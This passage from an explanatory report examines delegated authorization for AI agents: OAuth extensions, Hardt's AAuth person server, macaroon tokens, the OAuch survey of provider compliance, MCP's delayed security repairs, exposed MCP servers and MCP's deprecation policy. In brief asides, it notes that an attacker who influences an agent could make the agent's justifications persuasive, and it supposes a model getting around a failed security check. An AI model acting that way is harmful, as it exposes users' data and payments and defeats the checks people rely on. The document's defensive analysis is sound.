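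Parecki and five others, from companies including Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta, wrote the draft. By September 2026 an IETF working group on workload identity had adopted Kasselman and colleagues' text as the basis for its own document, although the group can still change the content.

Tobin South and colleagues argued for extending OAuth in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). They proposed keeping the user's ID token from OpenID Connect and adding a credential that would describe the agent and a delegation token that would record that the user had authorized that agent and within what limits. Websites could then check who was responsible for an agent without replacing their login systems. South and colleagues also wanted software to translate a user's plain-language instructions into access rules that a person could inspect, because a model's reading of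 an instruction is a poor safeguard.

The OpenID Foundation's 2025 paper on agent identity finds existing standards adequate for agents that work within one organization and act promptly on a user's request, but identifies larger gaps when agents cross between organizations, work while the user is away or pass tasks to other agents. For those cases, it calls for delegation that keeps the agent and the user distinct and passes on fewer rights at every step. It also warns that companies will build incompatible systems if they each solve the problem alone.

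### Three proposals named AAuth

Other engineers have proposed new protocols or larger changes, and three of the proposals share the name AAuth. The first two build on OAuth. *AAuth* (White, 2025) describes an agent that requests access from the authorization server and waits for the user's approval. The agent can check repeatedly for approval, or keep a connection open and receive the token as soon as it is ready. A related proposal by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White is for agents that people reach by telephone or text message, where the agent cannot open a login page.

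The third is a new protocol by Dick Hardt, the editor of OAuth 2.0. In January, *Agent Auth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) set out a system without bearer tokens or shared secrets. The September 25 version of *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) gives every running copy of an agent its own identifier and a key, which it uses to sign every request. Ana also chooses a person server, which represents her, records what her agents do and asks for her consent when necessary.

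If everyone involved in her trip used this protocol, the travel agent would reach the booking agent as follows:

1. Ana approves a "mission" at her person server. It is mainly a description in ordinary language, such as "Book a trip to Lisbon for under €800".
2. Her assistant calls the travel agent with a token that works only with the assistant's key and that identifies her person server.
3. The travel agent sends this token to the person server as evidence that it is working for Ana, and signs the request with its own key.
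4. The person server checks that the token was meant for the travel agent and that the request fits the mission. It then issues a token that identifies Ana to the booking agent.
5. The booking agent replies with a signed description of the access required. The travel agent takes this back to the person server and receives the final token.

If a step further down the chain requires Ana's approval, the agents pass the request back to her assistant, which can show her the right page.

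Hardt rejects the rule that rights must shrink at each step of delegation. In his example, a flight booking service needs permission to charge a card through a payment processor. Neither the user nor the first agent could do this directly, so the rule would block a normal purchase. In AAuth, the person server instead checks each step against the mission.

He also removed the `act` claim, which earlier versions had used. A service can already identify the caller from the signature on the request. It usually has no relationship with the agents further back in the chain and cannot judge them, and listing them would reveal to every service which tools Ana uses. Only her person server keeps the full chain. Prasad and colleagues, by contrast, want the parties to be able to verify a recorded path, even if some see only part of it. A calendar company investigating a break-in would want such a path,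 but Ana may prefer that a hotel website not learn which assistant she has.

The person server's record makes revocation more orderly than in token exchange. When the person server revokes the assistant's token for the travel agent, it should also revoke the tokens it issued further down the chain because of that token. It notifies each service and receives a report if one does not respond. If a notice does not arrive, the tokens that carry Ana's identity or permissions still expire within an hour. A token issued further down the chain also cannot expire later than the one it came from.

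A person server therefore concentrates trust much as an employer's identity provider does, although Ana can choose who runs it. It may also make poor decisions. Hardt expects a person or an AI system to decide, for example, whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. The agent gives its own reasons for each request, and an attacker who influences the agent could make those reasons persuasive. People approved most of the unwanted actions in Yan's experiment, and they might approve these requests too.

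Hardt argues that so many changes would make OAuth unrecognizable to its users. He cites MCP, which needed dynamic registration as soon as it adopted OAuth. Dynamic registration gives an agent a different `client_id` at every server. Part of this criticism is out of date, because MCP deprecated dynamic registration two months before this version of his draft, and a client ID metadata document gives a program the same identifier everywhere. DPoP can also tie OAuth tokens to a key. But a metadata document identifies a program, not a running copy of it, so AAuth would still make it easier to block one compromised copy without blocking the others.

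Researchers have also spent years attacking OAuth and have proved security properties for detailed models of it. A new protocol starts without that evidence, and even a sound design may go unused. GNAP, which the IETF published as a standard in October 2024, already offered key-bound tokens and support for clients without prior registration, but MCP's developers chose OAuth five months later. Hardt considers GNAP too flexible because its implementers must make dozens of choices before their systems work together. That was also the main complaint about OAuth 2.0. AAuth prescribes one token format and one way to prove possession of a key. In September 2026 it was still an individual draft that no IETF working group had adopted.

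### Tokens that any holder can narrow

Another approach makes it mathematically impossible for rights to grow. Google researchers introduced macaroons in 2014, a kind of token to which any holder can add restrictions without contacting the server that issued it. They use HMAC, the function behind most OAuth 1.0 signatures. The calendar server starts with a secret key and calculates a code for the original permission. Each new restriction produces another code from the previous one:

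```
s0 = HMAC(key, "read the calendar of user-8120")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only December 8, 2026")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only until 18:00 today")
```

In Ana's case, the chain works like this:

1. The calendar server gives her assistant the first line of text and `s0`.
2. The assistant adds the date, calculates `s1`, and sends the travel agent both lines of text and `s1`, but not `s0`.
3. The travel agent adds the time limit, calculates `s2`, and sends the booking agent all three lines and `s2`.
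4. The booking agent presents these to the calendar server, which repeats the calculation with its key. If it arrives at `s2`, it applies every restriction in the list.

The booking agent can only add restrictions. It cannot remove the time limit, because that would require `s1`, which it cannot compute from `s2`. This answers Tim Freeman's objection to signing keys, because a program can hand over part of its authority without giving up a whole key, even when no authorization server is available.

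Such a token does not by itself show who is using it, so a thief who copies it can use it within its limits unless one of the restrictions requires proof that the user holds a particular key. The calendar server must also be able to interpret every restriction, so agents from different companies still need a shared vocabulary for dates, amounts and actions. If the server uses a separate key for each original token, it can cancel all copies of a token at once by deleting its key, but cutting off only the booking agent takes more work.

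The rule that makes macaroons safe also limits their use for Ana's trip. Adding restrictions to a token that can read her calendar can't make it able to charge her card, so the booking agent would need a separate token from the payment company.

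## Optional rules, uneven implementation and slow repair

A protection in a specification helps Ana only if the companies behind her assistant and her calendar build it. Standards influence whether they do mainly through the words "must", "should" and "may", the last of which leaves the choice to developers.

Until January 2025, OAuth recommended but did not require that redirect URIs match exactly, so a provider could accept patterns and still conform. *OAuch* (Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, 2022) tested 100 providers and found that only 53% required an exact match.

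Making a rule mandatory does not guarantee compliance either, because the IETF does not check whether products follow its standards. Since 2012 OAuth has required authorization servers to compare the redirect URI again when the client exchanges its code for a token, yet 37% of the providers skipped this check. Fourteen percent accepted the same code more than once, which the standard forbids.

### The OAuch survey of 100 providers

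OAuch is a tool that tests authorization servers from the outside. A tester registers it with a provider as an ordinary client, and it then sends requests designed to break the rules. For example, it tries to exchange a code for a token without the secret the provider issued to it. If it gets a token, the provider fails that test. Philippaerts and colleagues wrote 113 such tests, based on nine documents. They chose 75 providers from the 10,000 most popular websites and 25 from the rest of the top million.

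On average, the providers failed 20% of the tests for "must" rules, 56% for "should" rules and 81% for "may" rules. The wording is probably not the only reason for these differences, since standards writers often make a rule optional because it is hard to implement. Providers also did worse on newer rules, failing 20% of the "must" rules in the 2012 standard but 40% of those in the newer security guidance, which was still a draft. The most popular websites did no better than the others.

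PKCE shows how slowly an optional protection spreads. Seven years after it became a standard, 21 of the 100 providers supported it and none required it. Nine of those 21 had the downgrade flaw.

A failed test does not always mean that an attacker can get in, because the researchers assumed a powerful attacker and clients with no defenses of their own. But when they tried four kinds of attack on providers that the tool had marked as vulnerable, most of the attacks worked. In one, they loaded the provider's approval page invisibly over a harmless-looking page, so that a user who clicked on the visible page would unknowingly approve access. This succeeded against 19 of 22 providers.

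Most operators did not know that anything was missing. Some still thought PKCE was only for public clients, and others assumed that their OAuth library took care of security. Those who did know gave several reasons:

- They did not want to break existing clients.
- The newer guidance was only a draft.
- Clients could protect themselves.
- Other work was more urgent until somebody demonstrated an attack.

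Philippaerts and colleagues reply to the first of these that providers could have added many of the missing protections without affecting existing clients.

Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2023), in *Revisiting OAuth 2.0 Compliance*, measured the providers again after two years. Compliance had improved, but many still lacked fundamental protections.

### How long the repairs took

The IETF published its first list of threats to OAuth 2.0, RFC 6819, in January 2013, three months after the standard. The list describes 49 threats and possible defenses, but does not rank the defenses by importance. The current guidance, RFC 9700 by Lodderstedt and colleagues, came 12 years later and adds to the earlier list without replacing it. RFC 9700 explains that developers needed more specific instructions because attackers were still exploiting weaknesses from that list.

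Hardt and colleagues are writing OAuth 2.1 to combine the 2012 standard with later guidance and remove features that proved insecure. In March 2025 the editors planned to start the working group's final round of comments before its July meeting, according to slides from an IETF session. In September 2026 they published version 16, which was still a draft.

This table compares when people first described five flaws with when OAuth's guidance and MCP required a repair:

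| Flaw | First described | OAuth guidance requires a repair | MCP requires a repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loose matching of redirect URIs | By January 2013 | January 2025 | March 2025, through the OAuth 2.1 draft |
| Use of stolen authorization codes | By 2015 | January 2025, for all public clients | March 2025 |
| Mix-up attack | November 2015 | January 2025 | July 2026, if the response names an issuer |
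| Tokens accepted by the wrong service | September 2010 | Only recommended, January 2025 | June 2025 |
| Use of stolen bearer tokens | 2010 | Only recommended, January 2025 | Not required |

MCP's maintainers adopted the first two repairs in the first revision with authorization rules, about two months after the IETF published its guidance. They went further than the IETF on audiences. But they had launched MCP in November 2024 with no authorization rules, when all five flaws had been public for at least about nine years.

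MCP's repair for the mix-up attack is the clearest case of avoidable delay. When MCP got its first authorization rules, the standard for `iss` was three years old and the IETF's guidance already required some defense against the attack. MCP's maintainers took another 16 months to require the `iss` check. Tabata (2026) stresses in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the July changes to authorization introduced a fundamentally new concept. They applied practices that OAuth developers had known for years.

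In some ways, OAuth's maintainers were faster than the dates suggest. They had to work out the repairs and agree on them with companies that already had many clients, while MCP's maintainers could copy finished text. The IETF's guidance also existed as a draft long before January 2025, and by 2022 that draft required exact matching. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth)* page lists a separate draft on open redirectors from February 2016, which expired. But the delay in publishing a final document mattered, because some operators in the OAuch survey ignored the guidance on the grounds that it was not yet official.

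### How many MCP servers ask for credentials

Zhou and colleagues counted 7,973 live remote MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication, 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth, and 2,312 (29%) used fixed tokens or API keys. All of these servers can conform to MCP, because its authorization rules are optional.

The first figure overstates the danger. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data, though the study does not report the sample size. One server, however, belonged to a company's customer records system and let anyone who connected search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use.

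The servers counted in the OAuth figure are not necessarily safe. The researchers found at least one flaw in each of the 119 they tested from start to finish, and 325 flaws in total, including the 114 debatable cases of open registration.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* gives a larger count, 12,520 services at 8,758 network addresses on April 28, 2026. Of these services, 687 offered ways to control a system, such as running commands. The two counts used different search methods, so the difference does not measure growth. Censys also reports that 89.4% of services used the March 2025 version of MCP, two revisions behind the version current at the time. That share may partly reflect which version the scanner proposed, because MCP servers then replied with the client's proposed version if they supported it.

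Both counts predate the July 2026 revision, and no later count appears to be public, so there is no evidence yet on whether the revision changed how servers authenticate their callers.

### Strict profiles and certification

A profile is a document that makes some of a flexible standard's options compulsory. The best-known profile of OAuth is FAPI, which the OpenID Foundation wrote for banking. OAuth's general guidance only recommends tokens that are tied to a key, but FAPI 2.0 requires them and lets developers choose between DPoP and mutual TLS. None of the 100 providers in the OAuch survey supported mutual TLS, so FAPI requires much more than ordinary providers had built.

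MCP's authorization rules are also a profile of OAuth, since they require PKCE and audience checks. Unlike a bank that has to follow FAPI, an MCP server can ignore these rules. MCP also has no stricter level for services such as banks. A2A's developers did not write a profile, so two A2A agents that both use OAuth may still have different protections.

The OpenID Foundation also tests products and certifies those that pass. In the OAuch survey, the providers that supported OpenID Connect failed 16% of the tests for "must" rules, compared with 20% for all providers. Philippaerts and colleagues suggest that the Foundation's tests may explain the difference, as several of these providers were certified. But companies that seek certification may already be more careful. The Foundation's tests did not cover the newer security guidance because it was still a draft, so a certified provider could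 lack the protections it recommends.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has had official tests since January 23, 2026, and the project began to rank its SDKs a month later. According to the project's *SDK Tiers*, an SDK must pass every applicable test to be in Tier 1 and 80% of them to be in Tier 2. Tier 3 has no minimum. If a Tier 1 SDK fails a test for four weeks in a row, the project may move it down.

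Since 2026, a proposal that changes how MCP programs behave toward one another also needs a test before it becomes final. According to Model Context Protocol, a test shows what every program has to do, while an example program shows only that developers can build the feature. Writing the test can also reveal that two developers have read the same sentence differently.

In the tests, breaking a "must" rule counts as a failure, breaking a "should" rule produces a warning, and "may" rules need no test. An SDK can therefore reach Tier 1 without following MCP's recommendations. The new requirement also does not apply to older proposals, so it does not guarantee a test for every rule from 2025.

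An August 2026 audit found that the official PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, according to Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*. It failed 38 of the 39 authorization tests. Its maintainers list these failures openly and plan to fix them. The SDK is in Tier 3, so it is not typical of the best-supported SDKs. But a developer who builds an assistant with it has to write most of the authorization checks, including the issuer check.

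These tests measure the libraries, not the thousands of servers that companies run with them. Anyone may run the tests on their own software, but doing so is optional. A similar test for A2A could check that an agent refuses requests without valid credentials, but not how the caller got those credentials, because A2A has no rules for that.

### Formal analysis

When Fett and colleagues published their formal analysis of OAuth 2.0 in 2016, companies had been using the protocol for more than three years, so every repair had to reach software that was already running. A later analysis of FAPI was more useful to FAPI's developers. The researchers tried to prove FAPI secure, found new attacks wherever a proof failed, and then proved a corrected version secure.

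A security proof covers only the attackers in its model. For FAPI, the researchers included an attacker who controls the address where clients exchange codes for tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues left this attacker out of OAuth's general guidance because a client can avoid wrong addresses by reading the authorization server's published metadata. That reasoning is weaker in MCP, where a malicious tool server can control which metadata the client reads, as the Python SDK flaw showed.

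MCP's process requires a working example and tests before a proposal becomes final, but it does not require formal analysis. The existing proofs for OAuth do not automatically apply to MCP, which adds a discovery step and a new way to identify clients. Researchers could extend their models to cover both additions, but they would have to recheck their results after each revision. A2A would be harder to analyze because its specification leaves out the steps where attacks on OAuth took place.

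A sound security proof does not protect a provider that ignores the rules the proof assumes. Philippaerts and colleagues began their survey because new vulnerabilities kept appearing in products even though researchers had proved the protocol secure.

### Safe defaults in libraries

Many developers never read the standards and rely on a library. This works well if the library applies the protections by default. In the OAuch survey, some operators had trusted libraries with unsafe default settings, or had written parts of the login process themselves, such as the approval page, without knowing what those parts needed.

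Providers can also protect carelessly built clients by rejecting requests without PKCE. The researchers looked for websites that offered login through any of 12 large providers and found that almost none used PKCE or the similar protection in OpenID Connect. Most of these providers supported at least one of the two but did not require it.

The effect is stronger in MCP because so many developers use the official SDKs. A secure default in an SDK protects every program that updates to it, and a mistake exposes every program that uses the affected feature. A2A's developers can offer safe defaults for sending and checking credentials, but each company still has to decide what a credential permits.

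### Too many documents

OAuth's extensions repaired its flaws without breaking older software, but they spread the rules across several documents. A developer writing a secure authorization server needs the 2012 standard, the separate standards for bearer tokens, PKCE and `iss`, the list of threats and the current security guidance. In the OAuch survey, providers were almost three times less likely to follow a rule that appeared only in the security guidance than one that was also in the original standard. Part of that difference comes from the age and draft status of the guidance, but most operators had not known about the protections they lacked.

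MCP's authorization pages help by listing the documents that apply, but developers still have to read those documents. An MCP client needs rules from at least four more documents than a conventional OAuth client: two for finding the authorization server and its addresses, one for the `resource` parameter and one for client ID metadata documents. The first three are finished standards, but the last is still a draft, so it can change while developers build on it.

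The IETF is also updating its January 2025 guidance. OAuth 2.1 will combine many of the older rules in one document, but developers will have to follow the separate documents until companies adopt it.

### Who decides

Several organizations share control over these rules. The IETF maintains OAuth. Anyone can join its working groups, but a document needs broad agreement and a steering group's approval. The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect and FAPI.

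The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, oversees MCP. MCP's Core Maintainers decide on proposals, and its Lead Maintainers can veto their decisions. The project formalized this structure in the November 2025 revision, according to Model Context Protocol. A2A also belongs to the Linux Foundation but has its own specification.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has also taken up agent identity. Its guidance can influence what companies buy and build, but NIST does not control OAuth, MCP or A2A.

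A small group can act faster than the IETF. MCP's maintainers could require audience checks in June 2025 without waiting for the IETF to turn its recommendation into a requirement. They also benefit from people who work on both MCP and IETF standards. Parecki, for example, edits OAuth 2.1, helped write the draft on client ID metadata documents and proposed MCP's extension for employers. But none of these organizations can make Ana's calendar company update its authorization server.

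### Frequent revision and the twelve-month rule

MCP's maintainers released five versions of the specification in 20 months. This let them add protections quickly, but developers had to keep changing their software. In March 2025, the maintainers added a way to send several messages together, then removed it in June without a warning period. The July 2026 revision also broke existing programs. The Agentic AI Foundation expected that most servers that only look things up would need modest updates, but that those that relied on sessions or ran long tasks would need larger changes.

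An AI model cannot adapt to changes in authorization, because ordinary code handles authorization before the model can call any tools. If the calendar server starts to require a value that Ana's assistant does not send, the model cannot supply it. It should not be able to, because a model that could get around a failed security check would be dangerous. Some people think that frequent changes matter less when the user of an interface is an AI model. API Evangelist (2026) discusses the suggestion that a model can reason its way through a changed interface as a person copes with a redesigned website. This may be true of a renamed tool.

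With the July revision, the maintainers adopted a policy on removing features. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the three states that a feature can now have: active, deprecated and removed. Model Context Protocol describes how a feature moves between them:

1. Somebody proposes to deprecate it, gives a reason and explains what developers should use instead.
2. If the maintainers accept the proposal, the feature becomes deprecated when the next revision comes out.
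3. It stays in the specification for at least 12 months from that date.
4. The Core Maintainers may then remove it in a later revision, or leave it in place for longer.

The maintainers chose 12 months as a compromise between some large companies that had called endless support for old versions "corrosive tech debt" and others that needed time to update. The period covers about two revisions, one for SDK maintainers to support the replacement and one for everyone else to adopt it. By comparison, OAuth 2.0 has kept its basic flow since 2012, so a client from that year may still work, but an authorization server that implements none of the later protections may still work too.

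Twelve months is a long time to keep a feature that attackers can exploit. The policy therefore allows a shorter period of at least 90 days if there is either a published security advisory or a known attack, and the problem cannot be fixed while keeping the feature. Dynamic client registration would probably not qualify, because an operator can reduce the risk by restricting redirect URIs and showing them to the user.

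The policy also depends on developers noticing a warning. Tier 1 SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code and should show a warning when a program uses one. Model Context Protocol suggests Python's `DeprecationWarning` for this, which Python usually hides. The policy notes that if an SDK supports only the latest revision, a developer who rarely updates could go straight from a version without the warning to one without the feature. It proposes that Tier 1 SDKs support every revision from at least the previous 12 months, but leaves that decision for later.

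The 12-month period applies only to removing features, so the maintainers of Model Context Protocol can add a new security requirement in any revision. They have already announced a stricter rule on `iss`, but they haven't set a date for it, so the companies that run authorization servers have little reason to hurry.
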